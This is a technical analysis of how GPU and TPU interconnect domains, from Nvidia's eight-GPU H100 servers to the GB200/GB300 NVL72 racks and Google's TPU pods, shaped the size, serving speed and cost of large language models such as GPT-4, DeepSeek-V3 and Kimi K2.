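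Nvidia never shipped that version of the H100 system. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives the cost of optical transceivers as one of the main reasons. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals far, so the links between servers need transceivers to convert the signals to light and back. Nvidia also offered 256-GPU domains built from the GH200, which pairs each GPU with an Nvidia CPU, but most customers who evaluated the GH200 found it too expensive, and it sold in low volumes. For nearly everyone, the scale-up domain of this generation was a server with eight GPUs.

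### The models in Nvidia's advertising

Nvidia's slides for the 2022 Hot Chips conference compare the H100 with the A100 on training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion. For inference, they use the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, which Nvidia called the largest generative language model in the world. Nvidia projected a 30-fold speedup on this model. In FP8, the model's weights would take up 83% of the memory in an eight-GPU H100 server, though Nvidia based the projection on 32 GPUs. Much of the speedup came from requiring answers within one second, which limited the A100s to 4 requests at a time and the H100s to 60. With a looser limit, the A100s could handle 8 and the H100s 64.

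The H200, announced in November 2023, was an H100 with more and faster memory (141 GB at 4.8 TB/s). insideHPC (2023) reported that systems were due to ship from the second quarter of 2024. NVIDIA advertised it with smaller models than before, promising speedups of 1.9 times on Llama 2 70B and 1.6 times on GPT-3.

Memory bandwidth had risen only 1.4-fold, so the rest of the gain came from capacity. Nvidia ran Llama 2 70B on a single GPU, which is possible on an H100 only at 8 bits or fewer per weight. At 8 bits, the weights leave 10 GB free for KV caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. Nvidia used a batch size of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200. So by late 2023 Nvidia was selling extra memory mainly as a way to serve more users of a medium-sized model.

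### GPT-4 and its smaller successors

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without stating its size. Two reports that summer put it at just under 1.8 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) covers both. In June the programmer George Hotz described a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In July SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active for each token, in a model with 120 layers and 13 trillion training tokens. OpenAI has confirmed neither account. The two accounts agree on the total but may well share a source, since SemiAnalysis's two active experts together have about 220 billion parameters, the size Hotz gave for each expert.

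GPT-4 was reportedly ten times the size of GPT-3, which was released less than three years earlier. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) calculated that if this trend had continued, the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimated that the leading models were far smaller, with about 200 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

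Erdil estimated these sizes from the models' speeds and prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. It served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and GPT-4 Turbo at 55 at most. He then used a cost model to estimate how fast and how cheaply H200s, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. A copy one-eighth the size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, though he thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very well optimized system might have served even the original GPT-4 at that price without a profit, so his estimate of 400 billion parameters for Sonnet depends on Anthropic charging a healthy markup.

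Any error in the reported size of GPT-4 carries over to the estimates, which also assume that the newer models had GPT-4's proportions. DeepSeek-V3, which came out the same month, uses about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, and such a model can be large but still cheap to serve. Low prices are therefore better evidence that a model has few active parameters than that it has few parameters in total.

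Still, the models with published sizes had shrunk too. By the index Erdil used, the best models with downloadable weights were Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and both outscored the original GPT-4. Among closed models, GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4o 129 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, with some overlap in the error ranges. Anthropic had promised a larger Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, but the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the promise had disappeared from the company's website.

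### Were the servers too small?

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Reiner Pope in 2026 that labs had been waiting for machines with enough memory. Nvidia's next scale-up domain, the 72-GPU rack, has well over ten times the memory of an H100 server, enough for a model of 5 trillion parameters and its users' KV caches. Patel thought memory might also explain why Gemini had seemed to be ahead, because Google has long connected its TPUs in very large domains. Pope agreed that larger domains were "a huge unlock" but wasn't sure how much of Google's success they explained.

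The sizes fit this idea fairly well. If 80% of its memory is usable, an H100 server holds about 256 billion parameters in BF16 or 512 billion in FP8. Erdil's two estimates and Llama 3.1 405B are all below the FP8 limit.

But GPT-4 didn't fit in one server, and OpenAI served it anyway. According to the leaked SemiAnalysis report, it ran on 128 GPUs, with tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of each server and a pipeline of 16 servers. These were A100s, which are slower than H100s and have no more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights took 3.6 TB, or 28 GB per GPU. So the memory limit of a single server can't have made such models impossible to serve.

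Spreading models over many small servers did make them more expensive to run. The same report estimated that GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and attributed this to the larger clusters and their lower utilization. With two active experts plus the attention layers, GPT-4 uses perhaps 250 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3. If these figures are roughly right, spreading GPT-4 over so many servers about doubled its running cost.

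### What a longer pipeline doesn't fix

Pope's reply to Patel was that a pipeline reduces the memory each GPU needs for weights but not for KV caches, because every server in it needs a batch of its own to stay busy. For P servers with E GPUs each and b requests per pass:

memory per GPU = weights ÷ (E × P) + (P × b × context length × KV bytes per token) ÷ (E × P)

In the second term P cancels, so the caches take up the same amount of each GPU's memory however long the pipeline is.

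The example in the table is Llama 3.1 405B running on H100 servers, with BF16 weights and 24 requests per pass. Each request has a context of 8,000 tokens.

| Servers in the pipeline | Weights per GPU | Requests in progress | KV cache per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 GB | 48 | 12.4 GB |
| 4 | 25 GB | 96 | 12.4 GB |
| 8 | 13 GB | 192 | 12.4 GB |
| 16 | 6 GB | 384 | 12.4 GB |

Two servers are just enough, since each GPU has about 64 GB of usable memory. Adding servers frees some memory for larger batches, but even if the weights took up no space, only 124 requests would fit per pass, while an efficient batch for a dense model on the H100 is about 300. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, fewer than ten requests would fit. The eight-GPU server limited batch size and context length much more than the number of parameters.

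Pipelining doesn't shorten the time each token takes either. If GPT-4's servers read every expert at 16 bits, a full pass through the model would take about 0.28 seconds on the first A100s. Even on the faster 80 GB version, each user would get fewer than five tokens per second.

In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) write that OpenAI nevertheless reached human reading speed, which they put at 8 to 33 tokens per second. They attribute this to sparsity, but sparsity helps only when batches are small, because a large batch uses nearly all the experts. OpenAI must have kept its batches small, stored the weights at lower precision or found some other shortcut. Small batches would also explain the low utilization.

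Patel and Wong put the limit of an H100 server at about 300 billion parameters for dense models if every user is to get 33 tokens per second. They assume that reading the weights takes half the time for each token, or about 15 milliseconds. In that time, the server can read about 200 billion parameters at 16 bits or 400 billion at 8, so their figure is reasonable.

A larger scale-up domain does speed up the reading. Pope pointed out that a single GPU's bandwidth rises perhaps 1.5- to 2-fold per generation, while the move from the eight-GPU server to the rack increased the number of GPUs about eightfold. He therefore thought larger domains mattered for model size because of their speed rather than their capacity.

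### Smaller models trained on more data

A change in scaling laws also helps explain the pause, independently of server size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues and recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. With GPT-3's training compute, the new law gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, less than a third of GPT-3's size. It also makes the recommended model size grow more slowly with compute. Ten times the compute gives a model 3.2 times as large, compared with 5.4 times under the earlier law. Erdil lists the switch to the Chinchilla law among his four reasons why models shrank, but the switch could happen only once.

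Chinchilla's recommendation minimizes the cost of training, but after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 labs also had large serving costs. A lab that trains a smaller model on more tokens than Chinchilla recommends uses more compute once, in training, and less for every token it serves. Patel and Wong wrote in 2023 that inference already cost several times as much as training, and that training well past the Chinchilla point made sense for any model a lab meant to deploy. Llama 3.1 405B had 39 training tokens per parameter, close to Meta's own estimate of the optimum. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about as much text, or more than 200 tokens per parameter. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta increased the training compute for its 70-billion-parameter model without changing the model's size.

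Pope roughly estimated how far this might go. When one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest near the point where they are equal. (For power laws this holds exactly if the exponents match.) He therefore set training and serving costs equal. Both are proportional to active parameters, so model size dropped out and the right amount of training data depended only on how many tokens users would request. He guessed 50 million tokens per second for two months, or a little over 200 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is about a hundred times the 2 trillion training tokens the Chinchilla rule gives. The inputs are all guesses about 2026, so the factor of a hundred could be far off. But more users do mean that a lab should train on more tokens, and with a fixed training budget that means a smaller model.

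Erdil gives three other reasons for the shift toward smaller models. Labs were starting to have models reason at length before answering, and a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one has to be fast and cheap. They were also training on text generated by other models, which uses compute without requiring a larger model. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, let them keep some of the large model's quality. In a 2024 talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Serving Frontier Models Is a Compute, Memory, and Coordination Problem*, Dylan Patel likewise described GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as smaller models trained for longer.

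Serving cost explains more of the pause than memory does. In FP8, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about a ninth of an H100 server's memory and Mistral Large 2 about a fifth. If memory had been the main constraint, their developers would have made the models large enough to fill it. Erdil also estimated that the hardware of 2024 could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for around $3,000 per million tokens. That was too expensive for ordinary use, but it shows that the hardware could serve much larger models.

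The two explanations overlap, though, because small servers were part of what made large models expensive. A weaker version of Dwarkesh Patel's idea could still be true, in which labs waited for machines that could serve large models at a good speed and an acceptable price. Larger models returned once the racks arrived, which fits this version, but labs also had much more training compute by then. Google would be the best test because it had large domains throughout, but it hasn't published the sizes of its Gemini models.

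### DeepSeek-V3, a model designed around its servers

DeepSeek-AI has described in detail how it trained and served a large model on eight-GPU servers with H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the links inside a server from 900 to 400 GB/s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a GPU could in practice send about 160 GB/s within its server and 50 GB/s to other servers. The link within the server therefore had only about three times the bandwidth of the link to other servers, compared with nine times on a normal H100.

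*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how these limits shaped the model. Tensor parallelism needs fast links within the server, so DeepSeek-AI avoided it in training. It divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. In training, unlike in serving, the weights can't change until a whole batch has gone forward and backward through the model, so some pipeline stages sit idle at the start and end of each batch. DeepSeek-AI wrote a schedule called DualPipe that feeds data in from both ends of the pipeline. This shortens the idle periods and lets the GPUs exchange data for one piece of the batch while they compute another.

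DeepSeek-V3 also routes tokens to experts in a way that limits traffic on the slow network between servers. Each of the eight servers holds 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts, so without a limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. The model instead picks the four servers whose experts score highest for the token, then chooses the eight experts from those servers. Each token crosses the slow network at most once per server, and the faster links within the server carry it to the right GPUs. Because these links are 3.2 times as fast, a token could reach 13 experts on four servers in the same time, more than the eight the model uses.

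Expert parallelism also works badly if some experts are used much more than others, because all the GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-AI gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts are chosen. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

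DeepSeek-AI also did most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8, which no one had publicly shown to work in training at this scale. To limit rounding errors, it gave every group of 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so an unusually large number reduces precision only within its own group or block. Hopper GPUs keep only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, so the software moved the running total to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16.

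Zhao and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours, this comes to about 386 teraFLOP/s per GPU, close to the 400 that Meta got from unrestricted H100s. Meta trained in BF16, while DeepSeek-AI used FP8, which has a higher peak speed, so DeepSeek-AI reached a smaller share of its chips' peak. The faster arithmetic seems to have roughly made up for the slower links and the extra work of a mixture of experts.

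DeepSeek-AI compressed the KV cache for serving. Other models of the time shrank theirs by letting several attention heads share keys and values, but Qwen-2.5 72B, which does this, still needs 328 KB per token. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which it reconstructs the keys and values of all heads, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. At two bytes per number over 61 layers, the cache takes 70 KB per token.

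Spreading the experts over 320 GPUs in decode removed the memory bottleneck but created one in the network. A GPU that holds one expert per layer has only about 2.6 GB of expert weights to read, which takes less than a millisecond. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long the network exchanges take if each GPU sends out 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, counting the shared one, and is represented by about 7,000 numbers, each taking one byte on the way out and two on the way back. At 50 GB/s, the exchange takes 121 microseconds. The GPUs alternate between two batches, computing one while they exchange data for the other, so each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 67 tokens per second, unless the model drafts tokens ahead, as DeepSeek-V3 was trained to do.

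With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues call that figure purely theoretical, and it leaves out the fixed delay of each exchange. But it supports Pope's view that small domains limit speed more than capacity. DeepSeek-AI could run a model too large for any H100 server, but the scale-out network capped the model's speed.

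Both papers recommend changes to chip makers. During training, 20 of each GPU's 132 processor cores only moved data, so DeepSeek-AI asks for a separate communication processor, as well as a unified network. It also asks for more precise addition in FP8 arithmetic and for hardware that applies a separate scale to each small block of numbers. Nvidia had already announced block scaling for Blackwell, its next GPU generation.

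## 2024 to 2025: Nvidia's 72-GPU rack and the trillion-parameter target

Nvidia announced its Blackwell GPUs in March 2024, together with a liquid-cooled rack called the GB200 NVL72. The rack joins 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain, nine times as many as an H100 server. Nvidia published projections for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and said one rack could support a model with 27 trillion.

A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, each about as large as chip factories can print, joined by a 10 TB/s link. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, describe the GPU's new FP4 arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as FP8 and gives each short block of numbers its own scale. They report that Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 scored 81.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in both BF16 and FP4. MMLU is a fairly mild check of FP4 because the model writes almost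 nothing, so rounding errors have little chance to build up.

Without the lower precision, the new GPU is a more ordinary improvement over the H100. Patel and Nishball (2024) point out in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* that most of the gain came from using twice as much silicon. In the rack, each GPU has 2.5 times the BF16 speed of an H100 and about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Nvidia advertised 30 times the serving speed, so most of that increase had to come from FP4, the larger domain and the choice of test.

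### From the server to the rack

Each GPU in the rack has 18 link ports, which Nvidia connects to 18 different switch chips. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch at 900 GB/s. Each of the 1,296 links needs two pairs of wires in each direction, or about 5,200 pairs in all. DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs* gives a similar figure of 5,000 cables, totaling two miles.

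The cables are copper. The Next Platform, a trade publication, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that optical links would have used 20 of the rack's 120 kilowatts. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-center computing business, said that a mix of copper and optics would have made the links and switches six times as expensive. At these signal speeds copper reaches only about as far as the end of a rack, so all 72 GPUs had to sit close together. They give off up to 1,200 watts each, or 86 kilowatts in total, so the rack needs liquid cooling.

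Very little of this was new in principle. Patel and Nishball note that Google had shipped water-cooled racks of 64 TPUs with copper links since 2018. Nvidia itself sold a server with 16 linked GPUs that year, then went back to eight with the A100 because each GPU's links were twice as fast and needed more of the switches' capacity. It had also designed a rack of 32 linked GPUs for Amazon before Blackwell. The change from server to rack looks mainly like a product decision. Nvidia could have sold a larger group of linked GPUs earlier, with slower links or at a higher price, and in 2024 it judged that customers would rebuild their data centers around one.

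Connecting GPUs across racks is harder than connecting them within one. NVIDIA (2024) advertised up to 576 Blackwell GPUs "connected as one", which would fill eight racks. With 72-port switches, connecting that many GPUs requires a second layer of switches and, at full speed, about 10,000 more links, most of them too long for copper. Buck told The Next Platform that the 576-GPU version was for research rather than production. The publication guessed that the network would cost almost as much as the processors.

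### The 1.8-trillion-parameter reference model

Nvidia called its trillion-parameter reference model GPT-MoE-1.8T. The Next Platform identifies it as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and the available figures support this. Patel and Nishball calculate that the leaked model, with 16 experts and 55 billion attention parameters, has 1.83 trillion parameters in total and uses about 277 billion for each token. Huang said in his launch speech that training the model took 8,000 H100s and 90 days. If it was trained on the 13 trillion tokens given in the GPT-4 leak, each GPU averaged about 350 teraFLOP/s, a believable speed for an H100.

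The rack suits this model well. In FP4, one of the 16 experts plus a copy of the attention weights takes about 83 GB, which is too much for an H100 but less than half the memory of a Blackwell GPU. Tirumala and Wong present fitting an entire expert on one GPU as an advantage of the new chip. On H100s, engineers would have had to split each expert across several GPUs.

For its 30-fold serving claim, NVIDIA assumes that each user sends 32,768 tokens, waits at most 5 seconds for the first token of the answer and receives 1,024 tokens at 50 milliseconds each, or 20 per second. The comparison is per GPU, between 36 Blackwell GPUs and nine eight-GPU H100 servers joined by 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. According to a footnote, all the numbers are projections.

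Patel and Nishball used their own simulator to find where the factor of 30 came from. Nvidia's chart compared the rack running in FP4 with the older machine, labeled H200, running in FP8. Hopper GPUs can't do FP4 arithmetic, but they can store weights in FP4 to save memory bandwidth. When Patel and Nishball allowed for this, the gain fell to about 18-fold.

Nvidia had also split each layer of the model across 64 of the older GPUs, which Patel and Nishball call the worst possible layout for that machine. In their simulation, raising each user's speed from 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second required extending tensor parallelism beyond a single server, which cut the H200s' throughput by 23%.

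The long prompt matters too, because prefill is limited by arithmetic throughput. Reading 32,768 tokens with 277 billion active parameters takes about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP. Eight H100s running at half their FP8 peak need 2.3 seconds, so two prompts that arrive together nearly use up the 5 seconds allowed. That limit rules out the large batches that would have made the older machine efficient. With 512 tokens in and 2,000 out, Patel and Nishball got a gain of less than eightfold. They allowed that software agents might one day read even more tokens per token written than Nvidia assumed.

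Tirumala and Wong's slides also show that Nvidia projected only a sixfold gain per GPU on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This comparison drew less attention than the projected 30-fold gain, which required a model too large for one server.

NVIDIA projected that 456 racks would train the same model four times as fast as 4,096 H100 servers, with about 32,800 GPUs in each system. Huang similarly said that 2,000 Blackwell GPUs could complete a 90-day training run on 8,000 H100s in the same time. Each Blackwell GPU would need to sustain 1.4 petaFLOP/s, which is 56% of its BF16 peak but only 28% of its FP8 peak, so he presumably assumed FP8.

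### The 27-trillion-parameter claim

The larger number comes from Buck, who told DCD before the launch that the domain "can support a model of 27 trillion parameters". The Hot Chips slides repeat it. Memory capacity alone reproduces the figure:

72 GPUs × 192 GB = 13,824 GB

13,824 GB ÷ 0.5 bytes per parameter = 27.6 trillion parameters

This fills every byte of HBM with 4-bit weights, leaving no room for KV caches or temporary results, so the rack couldn't serve any users. Even the weights wouldn't quite fit, because FP4 formats also store a scale for each block of weights. Nvidia now lists 13.4 TB of HBM for the rack, slightly less than at launch. With 80% of that usable and 4.25 bits per weight, the rack could hold at most about 20 trillion parameters, still without a KV cache. A 10-trillion-parameter model would leave about half of the usable memory for KV caches and temporary results.

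Bandwidth would have been less of a problem. The rack can read all of its HBM in 23 milliseconds, so even a model that filled the memory could in theory produce about 40 tokens per second for one user. The rack's CPUs also have 17 TB of ordinary memory, which could store caches of idle conversations but is about 40 times slower than the HBM. The 27-trillion-parameter figure is best read as a statement of capacity, and is 15 times the size of the model for which Nvidia projected performance.

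### GPT-4.5 and the late start

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when few of the racks were in service. It called GPT-4.5 its largest model but did not publish the size. It charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o and two and a half times the price of the original GPT-4. Chief executive Sam Altman said at the release that the company had run out of GPUs. In July OpenAI withdrew the model from its API.

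The following is inference. The price suggests many active parameters, and the date suggests that OpenAI served the model mostly on eight-GPU servers. If it had 5 trillion parameters stored in FP8, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have needed six H200 servers. Arranged as a pipeline, these would take about 130 milliseconds to read the weights once, limiting each user to about eight tokens per second. A GB200 rack would read the same weights in under 9 milliseconds. Such a model would have been slow and expensive to serve in early 2025 and much easier to serve a year later.

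But OpenAI may also have set the price high to hold down demand while GPUs were scarce. By then it also had reasoning models, which improved answers by generating more tokens instead of using more parameters, so it might have retired GPT-4.5 quickly even if the racks had been ready.

The racks also had trouble with training. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) found that nobody was yet running frontier-scale training on them, because the racks were unreliable and their software was immature. HostZealot's *Nvidia GB200 NVL72 Is Not Yet Ready For Training Advanced AI Models* (2025), a summary by a hosting company, names weak diagnostic tools and the copper backplane that links the GPUs as causes of downtime. Copper made a 72-GPU domain affordable, but a fault in the backplane is harder to contain than one in a server, where it affects eight GPUs at most.

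Better software alone raised the share of peak speed that H100s reached in training GPT-3 from 34% to 54% during 2024, according to the same SemiAnalysis report. Huang's example implies about 35% for the H100s. If the improvement carries over to a mixture of experts, the rack's projected fourfold lead would shrink to about 2.5-fold, not counting any similar progress on Blackwell. SemiAnalysis calculated that the rack had to train 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to match it on cost.

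### Measured serving speed

For serving, the measurements came out much better for Nvidia. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested the racks and older machines on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same 671-billion-parameter design as DeepSeek-V3. The H100s had a strong setup, with prefill and decode on separate GPUs, experts spread over several servers, and a method that drafts tokens ahead. Nvidia provided hardware access and its engineers helped tune the configurations, but the benchmark's code is public.

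The table compares the results with the projection. Three of its rows use SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which compares the two machines at equal precision in mid-2026. (Where the published figures are per dollar, the table converts them to gains per GPU, so those entries are approximate.)

| Result | Model | Tokens per second per user | Precision, rack / Hopper | Gain per GPU |
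|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's projection | GPT-MoE-1.8T | 20 | FP4 / FP8 | 30× |
| Simulation without the precision mismatch | GPT-MoE-1.8T | 20 | equal | 18× |
| Measured | DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | FP4 / FP8 | 15× |
| Measured | DeepSeek-R1 | 116 | FP4 / FP8 | 98× |
| Measured | DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | FP8 / FP8 | 11× |
| Measured | DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | FP8 / FP8 | 25× |
| Measured | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | FP8 / FP8 | 30× |

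Patel and colleagues conclude that Huang had promised too little. That is right for fast service, where the rack reaches a 30-fold gain at 100 tokens per second even without FP4. The ratios are so large partly because the H100 can barely run at such speeds and produces very few tokens per GPU when it does. At 40 tokens per second, twice the speed in Nvidia's projection, the gain is half what Nvidia projected. The tested model also has about a third of the parameters of the one in the projection, and far fewer active ones, so the measurements don't test the 2024 projection directly. They do show that the projection was the right order of magnitude, which many people doubted at the time.

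### What the larger domain contributes

Comparisons with the H100 reflect both the larger domain and the newer chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* comes closer to isolating the domain's effect by comparing the rack with eight-GPU servers that use the B200, an air-cooled Blackwell GPU. Both systems ran in FP4 with the same serving software in May 2026, on requests of about a thousand input tokens and a thousand output tokens.

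| Tokens per second per user | Rack, tokens per second per GPU | Eight-GPU servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

At 25 tokens per second, the large domain contributes almost nothing. Most of the 15% difference comes from the rack's GPUs, which run at higher power and are about 11% faster in FP4. Batches at this speed are so large that arithmetic takes up most of the time, and eight GPUs per copy of the model are enough.

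In the middle of the range, users need their tokens sooner, so batches are smaller and reading the weights takes up a larger share of each pass. The rack can then spread the experts over 32 GPUs (wide expert parallelism), so each GPU reads about 21 billion parameters per pass, compared with 84 billion when eight GPUs hold the model. The servers could spread the experts too, but tokens would have to travel between servers at 50 GB/s, one-eighteenth of the speed inside the rack. Those exchanges would take too long to overlap fully with computation, and the best server configurations all used eight GPUs.

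At the highest speeds, each batch has too few tokens for bandwidth to matter. Both machines use groups of eight GPUs for decode, and the servers perform slightly better.

Nvidia measured the same effect within a single rack in *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism*. Spreading DeepSeek-R1's experts over 32 GPUs gave up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU of an eight-GPU layout, at 100 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis found a ratio of 2.23 at that speed, or about 2.0 after allowing for the faster GPUs. The two tests used different software, but in both the larger domain roughly doubled throughput per GPU at that speed.

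With 64 GPUs, each holds four of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts in every layer. To keep the GPUs evenly loaded, Nvidia's software puts heavily used experts on the same GPU as lightly used ones, either in advance based on past traffic or while the model is running. Nvidia cautions that models with fewer experts gain less, because exchanging data between GPUs can take more time than reading the weights faster saves.

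The hardware alone doesn't determine the speeds at which the rack outperforms B200 servers. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found the rack almost three times as productive as B200 servers at 60 tokens per second and no better at 130. By May, it was only 1.2 times as productive at 60, and its advantage was largest at 125. The two tests used different settings, and the software for both machines was changing from week to week.

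### Kimi K2 and the shape of the models

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's reasoning version, ran ten times as fast on the GB200 rack as on H200s, and reports the same speedup for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large 3. Memory capacity can't explain the speedup, because Kimi K2 at 4 bits per weight takes up less than half of an H200 server's memory. NVIDIA attributes it to spreading experts over many GPUs and to lower precision, among other things.

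Not every customer saw a tenfold gain. According to the same NVIDIA post, DeepInfra, a company that serves open models, cut its cost for a large mixture-of-experts model from 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper to 10 cents on Blackwell, and to 5 cents with FP4.

Nvidia's reference model was a reasonable guess at the total size of later models, but a much poorer guess at their internal design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly uses about a seventh of its parameters for each token, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use about a thirtieth. Both have 384 small experts per layer instead of 16 very large ones, so an entire expert fits easily on one GPU. They need less arithmetic per token than GPT-4, but Kimi K2 sends each token to eight routed experts, compared with two for GPT-4. The fast links between GPUs were therefore useful for a kind of model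 that Nvidia hadn't featured in its projections.

### The GB300

Nvidia's 2025 update, the GB300 NVL72, kept the basic rack design and the number of GPUs. It raised memory from 192 to 288 GB per GPU and dense FP4 speed by 50%, but left memory bandwidth and the links between GPUs unchanged. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, Nvidia also cut the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and language models don't, from 37 teraFLOP/s on the B200 to 1.2 on its 2025 counterpart.

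The GB300 could hold a model of 40 trillion parameters, calculated the same way as the GB200's 27 trillion. But on its product page, NVIDIA recommends the machine for reasoning models, which write long answers and so need large KV caches. The extra memory is more useful for holding the caches of more users or longer conversations than for holding a bigger model. Reading all of a GPU's memory takes 36 milliseconds on the GB300 and 24 on the GB200, so a model that grew to fill the extra space would run a third slower.

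SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested the two racks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300's highest throughput per GPU was 1.24 times the GB200's, but at 27 tokens per second per user the ratio was 2.83, larger than any difference in the specifications. SemiAnalysis attributes this to memory. The model's FP4 weights take about 800 GB, which exceeds the 768 GB total of four GB200 GPUs but fits in the 1,152 GB of four GB300 GPUs, so the GB300 can run prefill on smaller groups of GPUs and still have room for larger batches.

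Memory may not account for all of the 2.83 gap. The GB300's best configuration near that speed spread the experts over 16 GPUs in decode, and none of the GB200 configurations in the results did so. Spread over 16 GPUs, the weights take up 50 GB per GPU, which a GB200 can easily hold. Tuning the GB200 the same way might close part of the gap.

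## 2022 to 2026: how Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sized their machines

While Nvidia's scale-up domain grew from eight GPUs to 72, Google was already connecting thousands of chips. A pod of its fourth-generation TPU, launched in 2022, had 4,096 chips with 32 GB of memory each, according to Wccftech (2025). That is 131 TB of HBM, about 200 times as much as an H100 server from the same year.

### TPU v4 and PaLM

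In 2022 Google used TPU v4 pods to train PaLM, a dense language model with 540 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, PaLM's training state takes 8.6 TB, or about 7% of a pod's memory. Compute was a tighter limit than memory. Training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one full pod eight weeks at the 46% of peak speed that Google reached.

Google split the work across 6,144 chips in two equal pods. Each pod had 256 groups of 12 chips. The chips in a group split each layer by tensor parallelism, and each group processed different training data. Each group also stored only part of the weights and fetched the others it needed for each layer. Only the gradients crossed the slower network between the pods. This layout needed no pipeline, so no chips sat idle while a pipeline filled and emptied.

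Reiner Pope, then at Google, and his colleagues also reported in 2022 that PaLM, with 8-bit weights on 64 chips, generated a token every 29 milliseconds, or about 34 per second. Reading the weights accounts for only 7 of the 29 milliseconds, and communication between the chips presumably accounts for much of the rest. Patel and Wong later estimated that an H100 server could run a dense model of about 300 billion parameters at about 34 tokens per second.

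### Torus, mesh and switch

A TPU v4 chip links directly to only six other chips, one on either side in each of three dimensions. The links wrap around at the edges, so every row of chips forms a ring. This arrangement is called a torus. Data for a more distant chip has to pass through the chips in between.

A full mesh links every pair of chips directly, which takes seven links per chip for a group of eight and 71 for a group of 72. Nvidia's rack instead connects every GPU to switches, which pass data between any two GPUs at full speed. Xu and colleagues explain that the number of ports on a switch limits how far a single layer of switches can grow, while a torus can add chips without adding links to each one. Routes between chips get longer as the torus grows.

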